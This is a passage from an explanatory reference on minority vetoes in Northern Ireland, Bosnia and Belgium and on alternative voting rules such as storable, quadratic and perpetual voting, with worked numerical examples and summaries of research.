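Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist (for staying in the United Kingdom), nationalist (for a united Ireland) or other. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence, lets 30 members sign a *petition of concern* about a vote. The proposal then needs *cross-community support*, which it can get in two ways:

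- a majority of the members voting, including a majority of the unionists and a majority of the nationalists
- 60% of the members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists

The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* covers the 2011 to 2016 Assembly. The 115 petitions concerned 31 bills and motions, because members often filed a separate petition against each amendment. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), then the largest party, had enough seats to file petitions alone and did so 82 times. In November 2015 members voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. The largest group of petitions concerned welfare cuts, which affect both communities. Petitions also shielded three of the five members whom the standards commissioner had found guilty of misconduct since 2012.

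It is less clear that the petitions paralysed the Assembly. The legal scholar Alex Schwartz, whom The Detail interviewed, found that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. But this count leaves out any bills that politicians didn't introduce because they expected a petition.

The parties agreed to reforms in 2020, and the UK Parliament enacted the main ones in the *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022*.

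| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 30 members, who could all be from one party | 30 members from at least two parties, or including independents |
| Delay | At least a day | 14 days, after which 30 members must confirm the petition |
| Use against penalties for misconduct | Yes | No |
| Use against the first main vote on a bill | Yes | No |

Members presented no petitions between the Assembly's return in January 2020 and January 2022, according to Parallel Parliament's *Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2022). A likely reason is that the Assembly had shrunk from 108 members to 90 and the DUP no longer had 30 seats. The Act can't be the reason because it was not yet in force.

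Unionists have since found that they can get 30 signatures together, and petitions affected at least three votes in 2026:

- In January a motion asked for observers from Northern Ireland in the European Parliament. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) record 50 votes for it and 33 against. That was 60.2%, but no unionist voted for it, so it fell.
- In June a petition delayed a vote on raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14. According to the Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility after Northern Ireland incidents*, an opponent of the petition complained that the proposal had nothing to do with unionists or nationalists.
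- In November a bill requiring a plan for training Irish-language teachers fell although 43 of the 73 members present supported it, as Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports. In April it had passed its first main vote, where the Act doesn't allow petitions, by 48 to 34.

The motion on observers had no legal force, and the parties had agreed in 2020 not to use petitions against such motions. But the Assembly had not yet written this into its rules, as O'Toole (2026) complains on behalf of the SDLP, the main opposition party. A committee was still discussing the new rules in June 2026. Changes to the Assembly's rules need cross-community support, so unionists can block a rule that would limit their veto. In agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*, the DUP's leader, Gavin Robinson, defends the January petition on its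 merits, calling the motion an attempt to move Northern Ireland away from the United Kingdom. That issue at least divides one community from the other, unlike the age of criminal responsibility.

The Agreement already has a procedure for telling such cases apart. A petition can send a proposal to a special committee, which checks whether it meets equality and human rights requirements. Slugger O'Toole's *One Bill, Three Stories, Zero Changes* (2026) argues that the Assembly never follows this procedure, so the signatures alone are enough. In 2026, the Northern Ireland Assembly's procedures committee decided to make even a statement of reasons voluntary in its draft rules.

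People in neither bloc lose the most. In the January vote, 34 nationalists, 33 unionists and 16 others took part. Twenty unionists could have defeated the motion even if everyone else had supported it, because the remaining 13 would have been only 39% of the unionists voting. If all 16 others had opposed it and everyone else had supported it, it would have passed with 81%.

*Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (Slugger O'Toole, 2026) describes a study in which Schwartz measured this disadvantage. Schwartz counted how often each party's vote would decide the outcome across all possible combinations of the other parties' votes, first under simple majority rule and then under the cross-community rules. The Alliance Party, which registers as "other" and is now the third-largest party, is decisive about 41 percentage points less often under the cross-community rules, and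 only the DUP gains. The calculation treats every combination as equally likely, although unionist parties often vote together, so it describes the rules better than it describes a typical vote.

Schwartz would keep the petition for subjects such as flags, language and national identity, unless the petition's opponents could show that a proposal does no appreciable harm to another community. A panel of judges would probably have to settle disputes. Schwartz doubted that the bill on Irish-language teaching would harm unionists enough to justify a petition.

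Others want to leave the safeguard alone. *Reform of a constitutional fundamental* argues that calls to weaken cross-community consent conflict with the settlement's founding principle, and criticises the UK government for changing the rules without the support of both communities. CAJ's *Written evidence on the Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern)*, a submission by a Belfast human rights group, warned before the Act passed that restricting petitions might achieve little if parties could block decisions in other ways. The strongest veto is refusing to govern. The First Minister and deputy First Minister, one from each bloc, can only hold office together, so either can bring down the government by resigning. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, did this in 2017 and the DUP in 2022. Northern Ireland had no functioning government for about five of the seven years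 after the first resignation.

### Bosnia and Herzegovina's two vetoes

The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 contains the country's constitution, which names three "constituent peoples", the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. It also divides the country into two *entities*, the mostly Serb Republika Srpska and the mostly Bosniak and Croat Federation. There is one veto based on the peoples and another based on the entities.

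Under *entity voting*, two thirds of the members from either entity can block any decision in either chamber of parliament. The lower house has 42 members, 14 of them from Republika Srpska, so ten of those 14 can block a decision. If a majority does not include at least a third of the members from each entity, the chamber's leaders have three days to find a compromise before this rule applies.

The *vital national interest* veto is used in the upper house, which has five delegates from each people. Three of the five can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people. The proposal then needs a majority of the delegates from each people to pass. If a majority of another people's delegates objects to the declaration, a three-member commission has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the Constitutional Court decides.

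The upper house also can't meet without at least three delegates from each people, so three delegates from the same people can stop all its business by staying away.

Members use some of these powers far more than others. Between 2006 and 2010, delegates invoked vital interest at state level only once, when Bosniaks objected to a non-binding resolution on a Croat public broadcaster. The court ruled that the resolution did not violate their vital interests. Entity voting blocked far more proposals. *Of veto players and entity-voting* (Bahtić-Kunrath, 2018) applies Tsebelis's theory to the laws of the same period and finds that entity voting is an important reason the country keeps the status quo.

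Politicians in Bosnia presumably prefer entity voting because it requires no reasons and involves no court. A duty to justify a veto seems to discourage its use, but politicians there could use entity voting instead. CAJ feared something similar in Northern Ireland.

The vital interest veto can still cause harm when delegates use it. In 2013 parents could not get identification numbers for their newborns because the old law had lapsed and politicians could not agree on a new one. After large protests, the government proposed a law under an urgent procedure. BiH Dayton Project, a website that follows the peace settlement, reports that Bosniak delegates blocked the law, arguing that the urgent procedure itself threatened their people's vital interests.

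Bosnia's constitution also excludes some citizens from office, because only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs can sit in the upper house or the three-member presidency. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was discrimination. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, regards carrying out that judgment as only a first step. It also criticises the excessive use of entity voting and the vague definition of vital interest, which were supposed to encourage dialogue. In a later text, PACE welcomed Republika Srpska's decision to annul unconstitutional laws from 2023 to 2025, but still called for reforms that would guarantee representation for "Others".

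The deadlock has continued. According to the OHR's *69th report of the high representative for implementation of the peace agreement*, the state institutions had no regular budget in 2025 and began 2026 without one, while the budgets of both entities kept growing. The high representative, an international official who oversees the peace agreement, can impose laws when parliament fails to act. This power has limited the damage, but it also weakens Lijphart's third reason for restraint, because politicians can block a necessary law and leave the high representative to impose it.

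### Belgium's special majorities and alarm bell

Belgium has about six million Dutch speakers and four million French speakers, according to the Forum of Federations' *Kingdom of Belgium*, an older survey. Both houses of parliament divide their members into a Dutch and a French language group. On the most sensitive subjects, the constitution requires a *special majority*. Moving the border between two language regions, for example, takes all of the following in each house, according to the Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*:

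- A majority of each language group is present.
- A majority of the votes cast in each group is in favour.
- The votes in favour from both groups are at least two thirds of all the votes cast in them.

Suppose a house has 90 Dutch speakers and 60 French speakers, everyone votes, and a change needs a majority in each language group. Thirty French speakers, a fifth of the house, can block the change, and so can 45 Dutch speakers.

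For most other laws, Belgium uses the *alarm bell* procedure. Three quarters of a language group can sign a motion declaring that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. The motion suspends the bill and sends it to the cabinet, which has 30 days to give an opinion. Parliament then votes on that opinion or on the bill. A language group can use the procedure only once for each bill, and can't use it against budgets.

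Formally this is only a delay, but the cabinet works by consensus and, apart from the prime minister, must have as many French-speaking as Dutch-speaking ministers. The ministers therefore have to find a compromise or risk the fall of the government, which both language groups have an interest in avoiding.

French speakers have rung the alarm bell just twice since the procedure began in 1970, in 1985 over a university in Limburg and in 2010 over an electoral district around Brussels. Wasaweb's *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010) describes the second occasion. Flemish parties wanted to split the district, which would have stopped many French speakers in the Flemish suburbs from voting for candidates in Brussels. The government had already fallen over the issue, so there was no working cabinet to broker a compromise. After an election, the parties took 541 days to form a new government. They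 agreed to split the district and gave French speakers concessions in return.

Belgian vetoes are slow and expensive, but they haven't prevented change. Six major reforms since 1970 have turned a centralised state into a federation. Bosnia's vetoes have been much more obstructive. In Tsebelis's terms, Belgian parties are closer together than Bosnia's, and both Belgian communities have wanted to change the status quo, though in different ways. They can also trade, for example by exchanging regional powers for money. Belgium's alarm bell procedure is harder to trigger than Bosnia's entity voting, and it leaves the final decision with parliament.

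Belgium's 80,000 or so German speakers have no veto as a community. They have their own regional parliament, but their members in the national parliament belong to the French language group.

### Does sharing power prevent civil wars?

Supporters of community vetoes often accept that they slow government down but argue that the alternative is violence. Neither Northern Ireland nor Bosnia has returned to war, but peace might have lasted without any vetoes. Bosnia, for example, also had about 60,000 NATO troops after the war.

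*Institutionalizing Peace* (Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie, 2003) compared 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. It checked whether each settlement divided political posts, territory, military command and economic resources between the former enemies. The more of these four a settlement divided, the longer peace was likely to last.

Such comparisons can mislead because countries don't adopt power-sharing at random. Suppose war returns in 20% of countries where the two sides mistrust each other mildly, and in 60% of those where they mistrust each other deeply. If only the mild cases agree to share power, countries with power-sharing return to war 20% of the time and the others 60%, even if power-sharing has no effect. Now suppose power-sharing cuts the risk in the deep cases from 60% to 40%, but mediators insist on it only there. Countries with power-sharing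 then return to war 40% of the time and the others 20%, so power-sharing looks harmful even though it reduces the risk.

Bumba Mukherjee (2006) found that power-sharing agreements lasted longer when one side had clearly won the war than when the war had ended in stalemate, which makes this worry more serious. The balance of forces therefore affects how long agreements last, and probably also which agreements the sides sign.

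Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Lars-Erik Cederman tried to address this problem in *Who Inherits the State?* (2016). They studied former colonies, where British and French rule had given different kinds of ethnic groups access to power at independence, for reasons that had little to do with later threats of rebellion. They concluded that ordinary comparisons understate how much including a group in government reduces the risk of conflict. One explanation is that governments tend to include the groups they fear most, as in the second example above.

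Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min also found that ethnic groups without a share in central government were more likely to rebel between 1946 and 2005, especially if they had recently lost power. But they found that ethnic elites are more likely to fight one another when many of them share power.

Studies of formal rules are less encouraging. In *Powersharing, Protection, and Peace*, Scott Gates and colleagues (2016) used worldwide data from 1975 to 2010 and found that rules limiting what governments can do to people, such as those protecting independent courts and religious freedom, reduced the risk of civil conflict. They found little evidence that rules guaranteeing groups a place in decisions, which in their data include mutual vetoes, did the same. In a related study, Benjamin Graham and colleagues (2017) found that guaranteed inclusion helped democracies survive after a conflict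 but not elsewhere, while limits on government helped in both settings.

So the disagreement is mainly between research on who actually governs and research on formal constitutional rules. Nils-Christian Bormann and colleagues (2019) combined both kinds of data in *Power Sharing* and found that formal rules reduce ethnic conflict mostly by bringing groups into government in practice. None of these studies isolates the effect of vetoes. Hartzell and Hoddie counted shares of posts and resources, and Gates and colleagues grouped vetoes with other guarantees such as unity governments. The evidence for including minorities in government is therefore much stronger than the evidence for letting them block its decisions.

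## Can a minority be protected without a veto?

A group that makes many decisions can let a minority win some of them without letting it block any particular one. This matters most for yes-or-no decisions, where the proportional veto core gives the same result as majority rule and so does not protect a minority.

### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed *storable votes* in 2005. In the most studied version, each voter casts one regular vote on every proposal and has a stock of bonus votes to use on any of them. The side with more votes wins.

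Suppose a committee of five votes on two proposals. Two members favour both and three oppose both, so both fail under majority rule. Now suppose each member also gets two bonus votes, and the minority cares most about proposal 1 while the majority cares most about proposal 2.

| | Votes for (2 members) | Votes against (3 members) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 2 regular + 4 bonus = 6 | 3 regular = 3 | Passes |
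| Proposal 2 | 2 regular = 2 | 3 regular + 6 bonus = 9 | Fails |

If the three majority voters had also cared most about proposal 1, they would have defeated it by 9 to 6 and then won the other vote by 3 to 2. The minority wins only when it cares a lot about a proposal and the majority cares less.

A small minority may lose every decision even if it puts all its bonus votes on one. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) shows that when voters have one regular vote on each of two proposals and two bonus votes to divide between them, a united majority of more than 60% can win both. Its members cast two votes each on both proposals, which is enough to beat a minority casting three votes each on a single proposal. More decisions help the minority, because the majority has to spread its votes more thinly. With ten decisions and only bonus votes, any united group with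 more than one eleventh of the voters would have a chance of winning one.

### Storable votes in the laboratory

The rule is demanding because voters must decide whether to use a vote now or save it for later. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested whether people could do this. Students in groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row, and a computer randomly set how much each student would gain if a proposal passed or failed. There was no fixed minority. The researchers measured total earnings on a scale where 0% is what students would earn if a coin toss settled every disagreement, and 100% is what they would earn if the side with more at stake always won.

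In theory, storable votes should raise earnings from 0% to 37% for two voters with two proposals, and from 81% to about 86% for six voters. For three voters they should do no better than ordinary voting. Actual earnings matched these predictions almost perfectly. Most students did not vote as the theory recommended, but casting more votes when they cared more was enough to achieve those earnings.

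Casella, Palfrey and Riezman then assigned 167 students to fixed sides, mostly in committees of three against two. In some sessions everyone on a side had the same priorities, and in others each student had their own.

| | Shared priorities | Separate priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that the minority won | 22–26% | About 15% |
| Minority member's earnings, relative to a majority member's | 32–44% | 16–20% |
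| Total earnings, compared with majority rule | 2 points higher | 10 points lower |

The last row alone includes one session with committees split five to four, where the minority did better. Under majority rule the minority would have earned nothing, so its gains are large in both columns. But when two allies disagree about which proposal matters most, they spend their bonus votes on different proposals and often lose both. Storable votes therefore have the same weakness as the veto rules that protect only cohesive groups.

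Results based on real preferences are similar. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, asked voters in student elections which contest they would use one bonus vote on. They estimated that a minority with especially strong preferences would win at least one contest 15% to 30% of the time, and that 85% to 95% of these wins would raise total welfare.

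### Quadratic voting

With storable votes, a voter can add a second bonus vote to an issue as easily as the first. In a large electorate, a voter does best to put all their bonus votes on one issue, so the ballots don't show how much more that issue matters to them than the others. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) instead give each voter a budget of credits and charge more for each additional vote on an issue. Casting *x* votes costs *x*² credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

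Squaring the cost makes the price of one more vote rise in step with the number already bought. Voters keep buying until another vote costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares three times as much buys about three times as many votes. Lalley and Weyl point out that only a quadratic cost has this effect. The argument depends on voters expecting every extra vote to be equally likely to change the result. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, note that this is unlikely to be exactly true, but voters may not notice the difference.

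In the town described earlier, 60 people would each gain 1 unit from a proposal and 40 would each lose 3. Suppose there is also a second proposal, from which the 60 would each gain 3 and the 40 would each lose 1, and everyone gets ten credits.

| | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gain 1, 40 lose 3 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 3 = 120 | Fails |
| 60 gain 3, 40 lose 1 | 60 × 3 = 180 | 40 × 1 = 40 | Passes |

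Everyone spends 1 credit on one vote and 9 credits on three votes. Majority rule would pass both proposals and leave the town 60 units worse off than this vote does.

The example works because everybody has the same total at stake. Suppose the 60 are indifferent to the other proposal. Each of them then spends all ten credits on the harmful one, which gives them 3.16 votes each, and it passes by 190 to 120 even though they still gain only 1 unit each. Credits measure how much voters care about an issue compared with the other issues on the ballot, not how much they care compared with other voters.

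Lalley and Weyl's original scheme avoided this by having people buy votes with money, but that favors the rich. Someone to whom a dollar matters a tenth as much will buy ten times as many votes with the same stake in the outcome. The usual remedy, giving everyone an equal budget of credits, removes the advantage of wealth but brings back the problem just described.

Because each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, voters can also gain by colluding. Suppose Ann cares only about one issue and Ben only about another, and each has 100 credits. Acting alone, each casts ten votes on their own issue. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two issues, each issue gets 7.07 votes from each of them, or 14.1 in total. Larger groups can gain more, and a person who votes under several names can gain in the same way.

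Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, replies that collusion usually makes the rule less efficient, but only slightly in plausible cases. Weyl helped invent the rule, and his calculations are approximations. A simpler reply is that if the ballot is secret, Ben can promise to help Ann and then spend all his credits on his own issue. This makes deals between strangers fragile, but it is less reassuring about parties, unions and churches, whose members trust one another.

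### Four Californian propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested both rules in 2016 on 647 Californians recruited online. The participants voted on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's ballot, and divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each one mattered to them. Half the participants then received one bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast an ordinary vote on every proposition, or cast fewer votes that each counted for more, down to a single vote with double weight.

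Neither storable votes nor quadratic voting changed any of the results. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from the participants for each rule and tried several assumptions about how people would vote. On average, a minority won at least one proposition in 35% of the samples with storable votes and 30% with quadratic voting. Total welfare, measured in points, was higher on average than under majority rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. When Casella and Sanchez applied both rules to the same voters, minority wins reduced welfare in about one in seven of the samples with a minority win.

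The closest vote was on making the police check people's immigration status and report undocumented immigrants. A narrow majority opposed the measure, but in the storable votes group its supporters cared more. A victory for that minority would have been a defeat for immigrants. These rules help whoever cares most, and those may not be the people who most need protection.

Politicians have so far used quadratic voting mainly to learn what people want. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it in 2019 to rank 107 possible bills. In 2023 a New York council member used it to poll Harlem residents on local spending. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes this poll as probably the first online quadratic vote open to an American official's whole constituency.

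In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias describe a pilot in Brisbane that compared quadratic surveys with ordinary ones that ask how strongly people agree. They randomly assigned councillors to receive results from one or the other, then recorded their votes on ten items. Both groups followed residents' views about equally closely. The pilot was too small to detect a modest difference. It tested only whether better information about how strongly residents feel changes politicians' minds, so it doesn't show whether a minority wins more when its votes are binding.

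### Giving past losers more weight

Perpetual voting, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, keeps a record of who has won before and does not consider how strongly voters feel. The motive, according to *Perpetual Voting* (2021), is that the losers may stop taking part if the same majority dictates every decision.

*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) describes eight friends who eat out every week. Five always want pizza and three always want curry. Under one of Lackner's rules, a person whose choice has won *s* times has weight 1/(1 + *s*), and the option with the greatest total weight wins.

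- In week 1, pizza wins by 5 to 3.
- In week 2, the pizza lovers' weights have fallen to ½ each, so curry wins by 3 to 2.5.
- In week 3, the curry lovers' weights are also ½, and pizza wins by 2.5 to 1.5.

After eight weeks, pizza has won five times and curry three times, in proportion to the groups' sizes. Many countries use the same arithmetic, the D'Hondt method, to divide parliamentary seats among parties. If 60 Reds and 40 Blues always disagreed, the Blues would win four votes out of ten.

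Lackner and Jan Maly proved that no rule of this kind is always proportional if its weights depend only on the number of losses, so the weights must take wins into account. Other versions use a more detailed record. According to *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), Perpetual Consensus moves weight from voters who have often won to those who have not, which also stops any group from winning more than its share.

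Taking fair turns reduces the number of meals people enjoy overall. If the friends always ate pizza, 40 of the 64 meals in eight weeks would please the person eating them. With five pizza nights and three curry nights, only 34 would. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies this loss when groups are given stronger guarantees.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues ask whether a rule can also ensure that nobody loses often. If two people always want opposite things, one of them must lose at least half the time. But under majority voting, someone can lose often even when there is little conflict. Suppose 21 people make ten decisions between *a* and *b*. One person always accepts only *a*. In each round, a new pair of people accepts only *b*, and the other 18 accept both. Option *b* wins every round by 20 acceptances to 19, so the first person loses all ten decisions,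 although nobody else disagrees with them more than once. Lackner's weights would give that person a win by the third round.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that if each small set of voters is rarely in conflict, some voting rule can keep each voter's losses to a small fraction of decisions. One such rule slightly raises a voter's weight after each loss. Always siding with the voter who has lost most doesn't work, because one voter can still lose about half the time.

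Perpetual voting also gives people a reason to lie. If all eight friends like a new Thai restaurant, a curry lover can claim to dislike it. The group goes there anyway, and the curry lover keeps a higher weight for next week. A bigger limitation is that every win counts equally, whether it concerns dinner or somebody's home.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects their interests. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. They think proportional power respects people more than equal power does, because equal power lets people who are barely affected overrule those with a lot to lose, and that it also gives people more control over their own lives. Towns already decide local matters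 without asking the whole country, and shareholders usually have votes in proportion to their shares.

They also prove that if each voter's weight on a pair of options equals the difference the choice makes to that voter's interests, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option that better serves voters' interests in total always wins. Majority cycles also cannot arise. In the town, the 60 would have a weight of 1 each and the 40 a weight of 3 each, so the proposal would fail by 120 to 60.

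The same method settles the 60/40 example at the start of this reference. With the first set of scores, each of the 60 prefers *a* by 1 point and each of the 40 prefers *b* by 10, so *b* wins by 400 to 60. With the second set, each of the 60 prefers *a* by 9 points and each of the 40 prefers *b* by 2, so *a* wins by 540 to 80.

The theorem also allows extra weight for the worse-off. Suppose a proposal would raise 60 comfortable people from 81 units to 100 and lower 40 poor people from 25 to 4. The gains total 1,140 and the losses 840, so it passes. If the weights are instead based on changes in the square roots of these levels, each of the 60 gains 1 and each of the 40 loses 3. The losses then total 120 and the gains 60, so the proposal fails.

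Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group that knows everyone's stakes still has reason to vote, because the size of a stake is often easier to know than its direction. Everyone living beside a planned runway has a lot at stake, for example, but some may support it for the jobs.

Deciding who sets the weights is harder. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a theory of justice, not mere strength of feeling, to define stakes, but people disagree about justice too. If the majority chooses the measure, it can decide that the minority has little to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a guideline and admit that it can be difficult to apply. Low turnout sometimes has an effect similar to weighting votes, without anyone having to measure stakes. If 21 of the 60 don't care enough to vote, the 40 win.

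### What these rules cannot exclude

All four rules can improve a minority's results, but none lets it rule out the outcome it fears most.

| Rule | What a minority gains | How its worst outcome can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Storable votes | Wins where it cares a lot and the majority cares little | Enough of the majority spend bonus votes on the same issue |
| Quadratic voting | More votes on its priorities | The majority buys more votes in total |
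| Perpetual voting | A share of wins close to its share of the voters | Its wins come on other issues |
| Votes in proportion to stakes | More votes where it has more to lose | Many small gains add up to more than its loss |
| Community veto | The power to stop any proposal | The outcome is already the status quo |

Suppose the Reds and Blues face ten decisions. Each Blue would lose 1 unit for each defeat on nine of them and 100 units for a defeat on the other. Under majority rule each Blue loses 109 units. Under perpetual voting the Blues win four decisions, and if those fall at random, the average loss drops to about 65, but it can still be as high as 105. A veto that the Blues could use only once would limit the loss to 9.

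Storable votes let the Blues concentrate their votes on the decision that matters to them. With one bonus vote each, the 40 Blues can cast 80 votes on it, and the Reds need 21 of their 60 members to spend a bonus vote there to win. Whether the Blues are safe depends on how many Reds care about the issue, and a united party could easily organise 21 people. The Reds could also put several disastrous proposals on the ballot, since the Blues don't have enough bonus votes to fight them all.

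Bonus votes do have an advantage over a community veto because a voter can run out of them. Orbán could block the loan to Ukraine over a pipeline and still veto the next decision, whereas a voter who uses a bonus vote on a bluff has one fewer for the issues that matter.
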